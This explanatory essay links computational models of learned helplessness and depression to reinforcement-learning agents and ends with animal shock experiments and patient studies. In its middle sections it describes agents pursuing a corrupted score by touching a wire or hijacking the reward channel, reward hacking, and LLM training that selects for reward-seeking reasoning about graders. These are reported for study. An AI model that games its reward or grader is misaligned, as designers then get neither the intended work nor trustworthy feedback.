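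If the tip is 100 points, fighting costs 45 and the robber loses 77% of fights, all values that occur in the task, fighting gains 32 points on average. An optimist who starts with two imaginary wins and two losses puts the chance of success at 0.5, expects to gain 5 points and fights. After three wins and a defeat, the estimate rises to 5/8, or about 0.63. A pessimist who starts with 0.8 imaginary wins and 3.2 losses puts the chance at 0.2, expects to lose 25 points and hands over the money. Because the pessimist never fights, the estimate is still 0.2 on the last trial. If someone made the pessimist fight the same four fights, the estimate would rise to 3.8/8, or about 0.48. The pessimist would then expect to gain 2.5 points from fighting and would continue by choice.

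Excessive optimism corrects itself, because an agent that acts too often runs into failures that lower its estimate of control. A pessimistic agent can correct its estimate if its choices are partly random, because it sometimes fights by chance and learns from the result. This happens sooner when choice precision is lower, and it never happens if the agent always follows its pessimistic estimate.

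Trying may not help if a person puts too little into each attempt. Solomyak and colleagues had 514 people hunt for treasure worth 150 coins on imaginary planets. One ticket for a vehicle to the treasure cost 40 coins, and three tickets cost 80 and gave extra chances to board. Players without a ride walked to the nearest location, which held the treasure on 20% of trials, so walking earned 30 coins on average. On a planet where one ticket gets a player aboard 20% of the time and three tickets 90%, buying one ticket earns an average of 14 coins after its price, and buying three earns 58. Someone who tests such a planet only with single tickets will conclude that walking is best. Most participants avoided this mistake and bought more extra tickets on the planets where extra tickets helped.

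Knowing how control depends on investment can also justify giving up sooner. A player who fails repeatedly with three tickets can infer that one or two would do no better, and so has no need to test them. On planets with little control, participants bought tickets on 47% of trips. A model that included this inference bought them on 49%, while a model that learned about each number of tickets separately bought them on 63%.

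*Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence* names two possible reasons to stop exploring besides a belief about control: a low average reward for exploring and the rarity of rewards. *Causal inference and learned helplessness* (2026) describes an experiment that varied both control and the frequency of rewards. It adds that being able to influence an outcome is often different from being able to get the result one wants. For example, turning a sensitive shower tap always changes the temperature but may rarely give the right one. Someone might therefore give up even though their actions plainly have effects.

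### From one setting to the next

The loop explains why passivity lasts in one situation, but not why it spreads to others. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) reviews the first learned-helplessness experiment, in which dogs received inescapable shocks in one situation and then failed to learn to escape in another. *Learned helplessness and generalization* (Lieder, Goodman and Huys, 2013) belongs to a line of theory that explains this as inference. As Granwald and colleagues summarise it, uncontrollable outcomes teach an agent to expect its actions to fail, and the agent brings that expectation to new settings as a prior belief.

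A simplified case shows how quickly this can happen. An agent thinks it is equally likely to live in a responsive world, where acting works in 80% of settings, or an unresponsive one, where acting works in 20%. It therefore gives acting a 50% chance of working in a new setting. It then meets three settings in which nothing it does helps. Each is four times as likely in an unresponsive world, so the odds rise to 64 to 1 in favor of an unresponsive world, and the agent gives acting only a 21% chance of working in a fourth setting. With the robber's tip of 100 and cost of 45, that is low enough to prevent a first attempt. Three settings where acting worked would have raised the chance to 79%.

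Carrying beliefs about control from one setting to another is sensible when the settings are similar. Moscarello and Hartley (2017), in *Agency and the Calibration of Motivated Behavior*, propose that people form a general estimate of their own agency from the outcomes they could and could not control. In helplessness, the error would be treating a new setting as more similar to the old one than it is.

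Granwald and colleagues looked for a general belief of this kind by giving 279 people a second task. Participants ran a factory and chose whether to pay for repairs that might save a failing machine. Every outcome was a loss, whereas the robber task also offered gains. A model with one starting belief for both tasks described the choices better than a model with a separate one for each. The belief was also fairly stable over about two weeks. Its link to mood was weak. More optimistic participants reported slightly more positive feelings in two of three measurements, and one of those results was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed three inattentive people.

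In both tasks, people give something up for a chance to avoid a loss, so the shared belief may not extend to very different situations. Granwald and colleagues also did not try to make anyone helpless. They do describe an experiment by Ligneul and colleagues in which people who had received uncontrollable shocks in one environment needed stronger evidence in another before they relied on a model of the world in which their own actions mattered. Maier and Seligman have since reversed part of their theory, and now hold that passivity is the default response to prolonged harm and that animals learn that they have control.

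### When reflexes take over

*Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Dorfman and Gershman, 2019) proposes that an agent that doubts its control falls back on reflexive responses, which psychologists call Pavlovian, over actions learned from their consequences, which they call instrumental. Animals tend to approach signals of reward and hold back from signals of punishment, even when this works against them. In one experiment, newborn chicks could get food only by walking away from a cup that retreated as they approached, and they struggled to stop running towards it.

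In this theory the brain runs two predictors. The Pavlovian one learns how much reward follows each cue. The instrumental one learns how much follows each combination of cue and action, so it has more to learn and is more easily misled by chance. If actions make no difference, the extra detail is only noise, and the simpler predictor does better. The agent mixes the two values according to w, its estimated probability that the environment is uncontrollable:

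V(cue, action) = w × Pavlovian value + (1 − w) × instrumental value

Suppose a cue leads to a reward 75% of the time if the agent waits and 25% of the time if it presses a button, and the agent has done both equally often. The instrumental values are 0.75 for waiting and 0.25 for pressing. Rewards have followed the cue half the time, so the Pavlovian predictor adds a value of 0.5 to pressing and 0 to waiting. With a Pavlovian weight of w = 0.2, the combined values are 0.6 for waiting and 0.3 for pressing. With w = 0.6, they are 0.3 for waiting and 0.4 for pressing, so the agent presses even though it has correctly learned that waiting is rewarded three times as often.

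The agent updates w by comparing how accurately the two predictors forecast each outcome. If it starts this task with accurate values and w = 0.5, w typically falls to about 0.2 after ten trials. Reflexes should therefore fade with experience in a controllable environment and last longer in an uncontrollable one.

Dorfman and Gershman tested this in two online experiments, with 185 and 129 people after exclusions for poor performance. Participants learned to press a key for one shape and to wait for another, and correct responses to either earned a reward 75% of the time. A third shape set the level of control. Pressing for it was rewarded 80% of the time in the high-control condition and 50% in the low-control condition. In both experiments, people had more trouble waiting, relative to pressing, when control was low, though the differences were small (0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations).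 A general habit of pressing cannot explain these differences, because pressing was rewarded more often in the high-control condition. The bias toward pressing also shrank with practice, and a model that updated w fit the choices better than one that kept w fixed.

These experiments used only rewards, so they did not test the predicted link to freezing. If a cue signals punishment, its Pavlovian value should count against acting. For a cue that brings a shock 25% of the time if the agent acts and 75% if it stays still, the same calculation favours staying still once w exceeds 0.5. Low estimated control would then produce too much action when a reward is in prospect and too little under threat, so a test that offers only rewards could miss the passivity.

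Algermissen and den Ouden, in *Goal-directed recruitment of Pavlovian biases through selective visual attention*, object that reflexive biases cause frequent slips even in environments people know well, where w should be low. They suggest that a person's plans also direct attention towards information about rewards or punishments, which then triggers the matching reflex. If so, someone could hold back under threat because they were attending to the punishment, even if they had no doubt about their control.

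## What theory predicts when an agent's value signal degrades

Each mechanism that psychiatrists have modelled can make acting less attractive to an agent. The agent may then rest, choose haphazardly or go after the reward signal, depending on how much it still values its other options. A toy model with three options and invented numbers shows how.

### Three options

The agent can do its task, idle, or pursue the score, for example by touching a loose wire that adds points to its counter. It chooses by the softmax rule with precision β, using these values:

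Task = p × k × 10 − 3

Idle = 0

Score = 2 × k − 1

Completing the task earns 10 points and takes effort worth 3. The agent believes that an attempt succeeds with probability p, which represents its belief in control. Touching the wire always works, earns 2 points and takes effort worth 1. The reward gain k multiplies all points earned but not the effort. It represents reward sensitivity in the models of depression, but it could equally describe a reward that has weakened at its source.

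A healthy agent has p = 0.8, k = 1 and β = 1. Each of the others differs from it in one number.

| Agent | Values of task, idling and score | Does the task | Idles | Pursues the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5, 0, 1 | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| Low reward gain (k = 0.2) | −1.4, 0, −0.6 | 14% | 56% | 31% |
| Low precision (β = 0.1) | 5, 0, 1 | 44% | 27% | 29% |
| Low belief in control (p = 0.2) | −1, 0, 1 | 9% | 24% | 67% |

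The agent with low reward gain tends to do nothing. It now expects 1.6 points minus 3 for effort from the task, and 0.4 points minus 1 from the wire, so it estimates that idling is the best option. It idles only 56% of the time because, at β = 1, its choices are still quite random when the values are this close. At β = 5 it would idle 95% of the time.

Low precision leaves the values unchanged. The agent still does the task more often than anything else, but its choices are erratic because a fivefold difference in value between the task and the score barely affects them.

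The agent that doubts its control expects only 2 points from the task, which no longer outweighs the effort. The wire's value doesn't depend on p and is still 1 point, so this agent is reward-seeking, and at β = 5 it would pursue the score 99% of the time. Someone who recorded only how often each agent did its task would see 14% in one case and 9% in the other, and could easily mistake the two for the same failure.

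### The conditions for each outcome

Comparing the values two at a time gives three boundaries:

- The task beats idling when p × k is above 0.3.
- The score beats idling when k is above 0.5.
- The task beats the score when p is above 0.2 + 0.2/k.

More generally, suppose the task yields a reward of R for an effort of e, and the score yields S for an effort of c. Idling is best when k × p × R is below e and k × S is below c. Pursuing the score is best when k × S − c is positive and larger than k × p × R − e. Whichever option ranks highest, the agent chooses erratically when β times the largest gap between values is well below 1. That product is 5 for the healthy agent and 0.5 for the one with low precision.

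A loss that shrinks every reward therefore leads to inaction, while a loss that affects only the task leads to reward-seeking, provided the score's reward still exceeds the effort it takes. Effort follows the same pattern. If the effort triples for both the task and the score, each is worth −1 and the agent does best by idling. If it triples only for the task, the task is worth −1, idling 0 and the score 1, the same values as for the agent that doubts its control.

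The two kinds of loss also unfold differently. When k falls and p stays at 0.8, the task remains the best option until k reaches 0.375, after which idling is best. The score is never the best option. When p falls and k stays at 1, the agent gives up the task for the score at p = 0.4, even though it still rates the task as worth the effort until p reaches 0.3.

When both k and p are 0.2, the agent in this model idles 62% of the time and pursues the score 34% of the time. A partial repair that restored its reward gain but not its belief in control would turn it into a reward-seeking agent that pursues the score 67% of the time, as in the last row of the table.

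Reward-seeking also requires a low penalty for touching the wire. If the penalty were 2.5 points instead of 1, the agent with low belief in control would mostly idle. The same fault could therefore make an agent passive in one environment and reward-seeking in another.

The toy model leaves out learning. Its agent already knows how much reward the wire gives, whereas a real agent would have to discover this, and an idle one might never do so. The model also keeps the agent's belief p fixed and ignores any uncertainty about p, though that uncertainty could make an attempt worthwhile for the information alone.

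It also treats the task as a single action. When every step of a task must succeed, small doubts about each step compound. An agent that expects each step to succeed with 95% probability gives an 18-step task only about a 40% chance, just low enough for the score to become the better option when k = 1. A loss of belief in control should therefore affect long tasks more than short ones, unless the agent can retry failed steps.

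### The scale of the reward

Psychologists use the softmax rule because it fits choices reasonably well. For one family of artificial agents, it follows from the goal of training. A *maximum-entropy* agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, α times the policy entropy. For a single choice, the policy that achieves this is the softmax rule with β = 1/α. The parameter α is called the temperature. Over longer tasks, the bonus also enters the learned values. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) gives the target towards which such an agent moves its estimate, averaged over what might happen next:

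Q(s, a) = r + γ × [Q(s′, a′) − α × log π(a′|s′)]

Here π(a′|s′) is the probability that the policy chooses the next action a′. The less likely that action is, the larger the bonus.

*Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) describes α as the reward scale of the entropy bonus, so how much the agent explores depends only on the ratio of α to the scale of the ordinary reward. If the whole reward shrinks tenfold, including the penalties for effort, so do the gaps between values. In the three-option model, this has the same effect as cutting β to 0.1, and the agent does its task 44% of the time. A weakened reward therefore makes an agent erratic if the penalties for effort shrink along with the positive rewards, and can make it inactive if they don't.

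The erratic case appeared in early work on these agents. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced a maximum-entropy method and varied the reward scale on Ant-v1, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. With small rewards, the policy became nearly uniform, so the robot chose its actions almost at random and performed substantially worse. The reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning for each environment.

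A follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), removed the need to set the temperature, α, by hand. The designer chooses a level of entropy as a constraint, and the algorithm adjusts α during training to hold the policy near that level. This works well when all values shrink by the same factor. If every payout and cost in the three-option model shrinks tenfold, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 restores the healthy agent's choices exactly.

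The same adjustment makes an inert agent worse. The healthy agent has an entropy of about 0.19 bits, and the agent with k = 0.2 has about 1.39. Tuning the second agent down to 0.19 bits would raise β to nearly 6, and the agent would then idle 97% of the time. Automatic tuning can restore precision but can't correct a wrong ranking of the options, so the agent follows the wrong ranking more closely.

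### Adding a constant to the reward

Subtracting the same amount from every option's value should not change how the agent chooses. If the healthy agent's three values each fall by 10, to −5, −10 and −9, the gaps between them stay the same and the agent still does its task 98% of the time.

This changes if the agent has a fourth option that ends the interaction. An agent that has stopped receives no more rewards, so by convention this option is worth 0, and the subtraction doesn't change that. The subtraction raises the share of the time that the agent stops from less than 1% to 99%, even though the difference in value between the task and idling stays the same.

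In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this result for AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run. AIXI assigns probabilities to what it will observe next, and these may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and takes no further action. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, the agent has a 10% chance of dying at that step.

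They first show that this is equivalent to a more familiar description, in which the agent enters a state it can never leave and receives a reward of 0 forever. The two are equivalent because neither the missing probability nor rewards of 0 add anything to the sum that defines an action's value. An agent can thus act as if death had a value of 0 even though its designers never specified that value.

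The main proofs concern a version of the agent that knows exactly how its environment works. An action that leads to certain death has a value of 0. If no reward is negative and at least one available action has a nonzero value, that value must be positive, so the agent will not choose certain death. If every reward is negative, every action that lets the agent continue has a negative value, so the agent chooses death as soon as it can. Subtracting 1 from rewards that lie between 0.2 and 0.9 makes them all negative, and so is enough to make an agent that would have avoided death choose it.

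In the usual theory of reinforcement learning, such a shift in rewards changes nothing, because the interaction is assumed to continue forever. A designer can restore this result by giving death an explicit reward that shifts with the others. Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently from ideal ones. They tentatively suggest that designers could use the effect as a safety mechanism.

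The same problem arises in practical agents when designers penalize each time step. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 points per step until it finishes a task that gives a reward of 5 points, and discounts the future with γ = 0.99. If it can never quit, idling forever is worth −10 and finishing is worth more however long the task takes, so the penalty makes the agent hurry. If it can quit at a value of 0, quitting at once is better than doing any task longer than about 40 steps, so the penalty makes it give up on those tasks. A value signal that has shifted towards punishment therefore predicts early stopping only if the agent can quit.

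The agent's beliefs about its risks also matter. AIXI has to learn how its environment works, and Martin and colleagues show that it becomes steadily more confident that it is safe, because it can never observe its own death, the one event that would be decisive evidence of danger. Suppose it gives equal odds to a safe world and to one that is identical except that it kills the agent with a probability of 10% at each step. The chance of surviving 20 steps in the dangerous world is only 12%, so an agent that has survived that long gives that world odds of about 1 to 8, whichever world it is in.

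This is the reverse of the pessimist's trap in the robber task, because AIXI keeps acting but sees only the outcomes it survives. The bias depends on AIXI taking risks. If the only danger is a cliff and AIXI never jumps, survival gives it no reason to think jumping is safe.

### When the reward channel is corrupt

Weak, scaled and shifted rewards still carry information about the task. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt and colleagues, studies rewards that may carry none. It distinguishes the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. The two can differ because of a bug in the program that evaluates the agent, a deceived supervisor or an agent that hijacks the channel. The agent has to earn high true reward even though its data about that reward may be corrupt.

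Everitt and colleagues point out that a systematically wrong reward signal is harder to cope with than a noisy one. More data helps only if the observed reward is right on average. If a noisy counter adds or subtracts a point at random after each pull of the 80% lever, the errors cancel and the agent's average still approaches 0.8. If a faulty counter instead adds a point to every pull of the 20% lever, the average approaches 1.2, and every further pull makes the agent more certain of the wrong answer.

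In the three-option model, a fault might raise the wire's payout from 2 points to 8. The score is then worth 7 and the task 5, and an agent with intact reward gain, precision and belief in control pursues the score 88% of the time. None of the models of depression describes this case, because the signal is too strong for the wrong option, and a more precise agent would pursue the score even more reliably.

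An agent that learns only from observed rewards can't always detect such a fault. Suppose there are two worlds in which touching the wire adds 8 points. In one, the designers want the agent to touch it, and in the other, the points are an error. If the agent observes the same things in both worlds, it learns the same things, but any policy that does well in one world does badly in the other. The agent needs either an assumption about which rewards to trust or a second source of information.

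Everitt and colleagues compare several possible sources of feedback. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers what a person wants from what that person does. The agent could also learn values from stories about how people behave, or from a supervisor who evaluates only some situations, which is called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. They judge the last two safest because of how their feedback is structured. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns what a state is worth only by being in it, so if the state corrupts the reward signal, the agent's evidence about that state is corrupted too. Feedback about the state from elsewhere can expose the error, assuming the same corruption doesn't affect that source.

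### What training selects

The three-option model describes an agent whose value signal degrades after training. During training, the signal also determines what kind of agent develops, and two lines of work from late 2026 describe this as a form of selection.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A trait can be any measurable feature of a model's responses, such as politeness. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the average level of a trait:

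change in trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose that 20% of a model's responses have some trait and earn an average reward of 0.7, while the rest earn 0.5. If a round of training multiplies each group's share by its reward, the trait's share rises from 20% to about 26%. This can happen even when the reward does not depend on the trait, as long as responses with the trait tend to do better for some other reason.

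*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* demonstrates this with a simple policy, a table that lists the probability of each action for each prompt. Its training method, GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above their average. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. As the equation predicted, traits that correlated positively with quality became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, even if it would have been useful.

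The equation also applies to degraded rewards. If every response gets the same reward, the covariance is zero for every trait and selection stops. If the reward is independent of what the model does but acting still reduces the net reward, passivity can spread. Suppose every response gets a reward of 0.5 and effort subtracts 0.1, so that idle responses net 0.5 and active ones 0.4. Idle responses that start at 10% of the total reach half of it after about ten rounds. This happens because idle responses net more, and it requires no belief about control.

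Reward-seeking could spread in the same way, as a pattern of reasoning. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward-hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through actions its designers didn't intend. In a well-known case, a game-playing program steered a boat in circles to collect points. Meinke counts this as reward-hacking without reward-seeking, because the program had no concept of reward to reason about. Conversely, a model might consider cheating on a coding test, conclude that a grader would catch it, and write the program properly. It reasons about reward but does what its designers wanted. The three-option model can't represent the second case, since it records only which option the agent chooses. The distinction matters for training because steering a boat in circles works in one game, while working out what a grader wants could earn reward in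 any task.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring how training spreads traits such as this one. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

*Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model, argues that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The model starts with a small probability of reasoning about reward. Even when that probability is lower, reward-seeking can still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The diversity required plots against the starting probability as a roughly straight line on log-log axes, so each tenfold cut in the probability multiplies the required diversity by about the same factor.

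A simplified calculation shows the mechanism, though not this exact law. In each environment, a model follows either a habit specific to that environment or a general strategy of seeking reward, and both earn the same amount. Each round of training takes place in one environment and multiplies the weights of that environment's habit and of reward-seeking by 1.1. Reward-seeking starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, and training lasts 100 rounds, divided equally among the environments.

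| Number of environments | Reward-seeking after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 10 | 84% |

With one environment, the habit and reward-seeking grow equally, so the odds never change. With ten environments, each habit grows for only 10 of the 100 rounds, while reward-seeking grows in all of them.

The result depends on how well each strategy carries over to other environments. Puria (2026) explains in *Puria's Shortform* that, in the *Physics of RL* framework, rewarding a behaviour strengthens the motivation behind it at the expense of others, and this effect spreads to other tasks according to how similar they are. The calculation above takes an extreme case in which reward-seeking carries over completely and habits do not carry over at all. A motivation such as doing what the user asked could also carry over to every environment. If it earned as much as reward-seeking,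 a variety of environments would favour neither. The argument for reward-seeking is therefore strongest where a model earns more by following the reward than by doing the intended task.

A strategy must also appear before training can reinforce it. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, where the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try first. Two models with the same reward and the same mix of tasks could therefore develop different motivations. This may be one reason why Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reward-seeking rose during the training of one OpenAI model, while *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3.

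## Experiments on animals and on people with depression

Most models of helplessness trace to experiments in which animals stopped trying to escape electric shocks. Later brain research changed the explanation of that result, and studies of patients have tested whether these models describe depression. The animal experiments give strong evidence that control over harm affects later behaviour, at least in male rats. The evidence from people is weaker, and some of it conflicts.

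### Shocks with and without control

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, set out to separate the effect of shocks from the effect of being unable to stop them. They strapped 16 dogs into a harness and gave each one 64 shocks to the hind feet. Eight of these dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. The other eight, the yoked group, received shocks of the same average length, about 3.5 seconds, but their panels did nothing. A third group of eight dogs received no shocks in the harness.

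A day later, each dog went into a box with two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. The lights dimmed at the start of each trial, and a shock began ten seconds later. The dog could prevent the shock by jumping the barrier before it began, or end it by jumping later. A dog that didn't jump received 50 seconds of shock, and the table records that failure as a time of 60 seconds.

| Experience in the harness | Average time to jump | Average failures in 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
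|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could end | 27.0 seconds | 2.6 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked shocks | 48.2 seconds | 7.3 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks | 25.9 seconds | 2.3 | 1 of 8 |

Dogs that had controlled the shocks did about as well as dogs that had received none, so the shocks alone did not cause the passivity. The yoked dogs could still jump. Maier and Seligman describe helpless dogs that crossed the barrier between trials, or jumped over it when someone opened the door at the end of a session. Dogs paralysed by a drug during the inescapable shocks also failed to escape later, so they probably had not learned a movement that interfered with jumping.

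Earlier control over shocks also protected dogs against the effects of later shocks that they could not stop. In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to escape in the box before they received inescapable shocks in the harness. They pressed the useless panel more than inexperienced dogs did, and they still escaped when they returned to the box. Nine other dogs first received shocks in the box that they could not end by jumping, and they gained no protection.

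The groups were small, and Seligman and Maier left out two dogs that had not learned to press the panel. This could make the group with control look better than it was, but even if both dogs were counted as failures, only 2 of 10 dogs in that group would have failed, compared with 6 of 8 in the group without control.

In 1964 the psychologist Russell Church raised a more general objection to yoked controls. An animal with control can end each shock when it needs to, but its yoked partner gets a shock of the same length, which may not suit it. Suppose that half of all dogs are sensitive and press the panel after 2 seconds, that the rest are hardy and press after 6, and that any shock longer than 3 seconds overwhelms a sensitive dog. No sensitive dog with control receives such a shock. But if the dogs are paired at random, a quarter of the yoked dogs will be sensitive and have hardy partners,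 and these dogs may fail later without having learned anything about control. Giving every yoked dog the average length, as Seligman and Maier did, increases the problem in this example, because the average of 4 seconds is too long for every sensitive dog.

Maier and Seligman replied that Church's argument concerns yoked animals used as a control group, whereas in helplessness research the yoked animals are the experimental group. The comparison is the same whatever the groups are called, so the bias is still possible. Experiments on the brain gave better answers to Church's argument.

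### Passivity as the default

The effect faded quickly, which was one problem for the original explanation that the animal learns to expect its actions to fail. Dogs that first entered the box 48 hours after the shocks escaped normally, although a learned expectation should last longer than that. Five of the six helpless dogs in the 1967 experiment still failed on every trial a week later, but they had also failed ten trials in the same box the day after the shocks. Like the pessimist who never fights the robber, they had seen no evidence that escape was possible.

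In their 2016 revision, the two researchers proposed that passivity is the default and that animals learn to suppress it when they have control. *From helplessness to controllability* describes the proposed mechanism, in which prolonged shock strongly activates neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a brainstem region that releases serotonin. This increases fear and inhibits escape. If the animal can end the shock, its medial prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits the raphe neurons.

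If a rat can end its shocks but its prefrontal cortex is not working, the original explanation predicts that it will be fine because its actions succeed, while the revised one predicts that it will become passive because nothing suppresses the default. Amat, Baratta and colleagues tested these predictions in *Medial prefrontal cortex determines how stressor controllability affects behavior* (2005), using muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, in male rats. The drugged rats learned as quickly as undrugged rats to end the shocks by turning a wheel, but later they escaped as poorly as yoked rats. Silencing the cortex made no difference to yoked rats or to rats that received no shocks.

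In the reverse experiment, researchers activated the prefrontal cortex of rats during shocks that the rats could not stop, and the rats later escaped well. These experiments largely avoid Church's objection, because they compare rats that had the same control over the shocks and differed in the drug they received.

Activating the raphe neurons with a drug, without any shocks, produces the same later behaviour as inescapable shock. This is harder for the original explanation to account for than the result in rats with a silenced cortex. Those rats could have turned the wheel without registering that it worked, and so learned that acting was futile, but the drugged rats had no failed attempts to learn from. The revised explanation also accounts for how long the effect lasts, since inescapable shock weakens a receptor that normally limits the activity of the raphe neurons, and the receptor recovers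 within a few days.

Being able to end shocks does not always protect an animal from becoming passive later. Female rats learn to turn the wheel to end shocks as well as males do, but later they are as passive as yoked rats, which had no control over the shocks. The females mostly use brain circuits for habits, which link an action to a situation, whereas males use circuits that track whether the action causes the result. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the females' prefrontal cortex, the females relied more on the circuits that males use, and control then protected them.

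Being able to end a shock changes only some of its effects. Rats drink less sugar water and run less on their wheels after shock, and the reductions are equal whether or not they could end it. Helplessness experiments are therefore a better model of passivity than of anhedonia, since a standard test for anhedonia in animals is whether they drink less sugar water.

### Animals that do not become helpless

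Many animals never become helpless. Maier and Seligman report that, of about 150 dogs that received inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969, roughly 100 failed to learn to escape. The others escaped as efficiently as dogs without earlier shocks, and there were no intermediate cases. About 5% of dogs failed even though they had received no inescapable shocks. Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' lives before the laboratory explained both why some resisted helplessness and why others failed without inescapable shocks. Touchant and Labonté (2022), in *Sex-Specific Brain Transcriptional Signatures in Human MDD and Their Correlates*, cite a study in which only 22% of mice became helpless.

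The difficulty of the escape response also matters. Rats that had received inescapable shocks pressed a lever normally when one press ended the shock, but failed when it took three. They could run across a box but not across and back. Differences in effort could explain this. Suppose that each press subtracts 0.3 points, relief adds 1 point, and a rat believes its actions have a 40% chance of working. The expected relief is then 0.4 points, which is enough to justify one press but not three, since three subtract 0.9 points. A rat that is 95% confident would press in both cases. A test with an easy response can therefore miss a loss of motivation.

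### Working for a better reward

In 1991 Salamone and colleagues let hungry rats choose between free chow and tastier pellets that they had to press a lever to get. Rats normally prefer to press the lever. When the researchers depleted dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the rats pressed less and ate more chow, which suggests that they still had an appetite but were less willing to work for the better food.

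Either a stronger aversion to effort or a lower sensitivity to reward could explain why rats switch to chow after losing dopamine. Suppose the pellets are worth 4 points, the chow is worth 1, and the effort of pressing subtracts 2. The pellets then have a net value of 2, so the rat presses for them. If the effort subtracts 4 instead, the pellets' net value falls to 0 and the rat eats chow. If all food loses half its value while the effort still subtracts 2, the pellets' net value also falls to 0, and the rat eats the chow, which is now worth 0.5.

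Tasks for people can separate these possibilities by varying the reward and its probability. In a task that Treadway and colleagues introduced in 2009, participants choose between an easy series of button presses for $1 and a long, fast series with the little finger for up to about $4. Before they choose, they see whether the chance of being eligible for the money is 12%, 50% or 88%. In a simple model, the probability of choosing the hard option rises with this quantity:

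β × (ρ × chance of payment × extra reward − extra effort)

The table uses an extra reward of $3 and an extra effort worth $1. β is 1.5 and ρ is 1 unless the table lists another value.

| Person | Chooses the hard option at 12% odds | At 88% odds |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 28% | 92% |
| Higher effort cost ($2) | 8% | 72% |
| Low reward sensitivity (ρ = 0.5) | 23% | 62% |
| Low choice precision (β = 0.5) | 42% | 69% |

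All three changes make the person choose the hard option less often when the odds are good, but only low precision makes them choose it more often when the odds are poor. A higher effort cost makes them choose it less often in both cases, by about the same amount, so they still respond to the odds as much as before.

In 2012 Treadway and colleagues reported that people with depression chose the hard option less often than healthy people did and adjusted their choices less to the size and probability of the reward. The weaker adjustment suggests that greater aversion to effort cannot fully explain their choices. Other effort studies have found smaller differences or none, and fatigue could also make people avoid a task that requires fast button pressing.

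### Reward sensitivity in patients

In 2013 Huys and colleagues published a meta-analysis that estimated reward sensitivity and learning rate separately. It covers 392 sessions in which 313 people did versions of one task. Participants see a cartoon face and say whether its mouth is long or short, a difference of only a millimetre or two. Correct answers earn money 75% of the time for one length and 30% for the other, so people who are unsure do better if they guess the more rewarding length. Most people gradually develop a bias towards that length, and people with anhedonia develop a weaker one.

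Depression and anhedonia lowered reward sensitivity more than they affected the learning rate. A low dose of pramipexole, which probably weakens bursts of dopamine, affected the learning rate more than reward sensitivity. This counts against the idea that anhedonia comes simply from weak prediction errors. People who had recovered from depression did not differ from others in either parameter, which suggests that reward sensitivity may fall during an episode and return afterwards. However, only 23 of the participants were in an episode of major depression, and a task like this cannot fully separate reward sensitivity from choice precision.

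An earlier study by Huys and colleagues (2008) tested the slot-machine model of control on 15 patients in a depressive episode and 17 healthy people. One task measured reward sensitivity with 300 choices between two stacks of cards whose chances of paying out changed slowly. In the other, participants imagined visiting 100 rooms in a casino and made eight choices in each, either returning to a slot machine they had tried or moving to a new one. Machines paid between 0 and 9 points. Payouts were erratic in the first 50 rooms and mostly reliable in the rest, so participants, like the yoked animals, experienced low control first.

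People who reported more anhedonia had lower reward sensitivity but a similar learning rate. The link between hopelessness and the belief that payouts were unpredictable was much stronger in the second half of the experiment, so hopeless participants may have been slower to recognise that the machines had become reliable.

A straight line based only on the estimates of reward sensitivity and belief in control separated patients from healthy people with 83% accuracy, correctly identifying 69% of the patients and 94% of the healthy people. The 69% figure fits 9 out of 13 patients but no whole number out of 15, so this count may leave out two patients. Labelling everyone healthy would have been right for just over half of the participants.

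This result is promising but falls short of a diagnostic test. The study included no people with other disorders, so the line may detect illness in general rather than depression. Patients were also older than the healthy participants and, for ethical reasons, were not paid, while healthy participants earned between $10 and $50 depending on their points. The lack of payment could by itself make patients respond less to points. Huys and colleagues found the same links with anhedonia and hopelessness when they analysed only the patients. This supports the links but does not show how well the line would separate patients from healthy people if both had the same incentive.

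### Too little exploration or too much randomness

In theory, a person who believes that outcomes are uncontrollable should explore less. The patients in the casino task only partly fit this prediction. They stayed with bad machines more often than healthy people did, which looks like too little exploration, but they also left good machines more often, which looks like too much.

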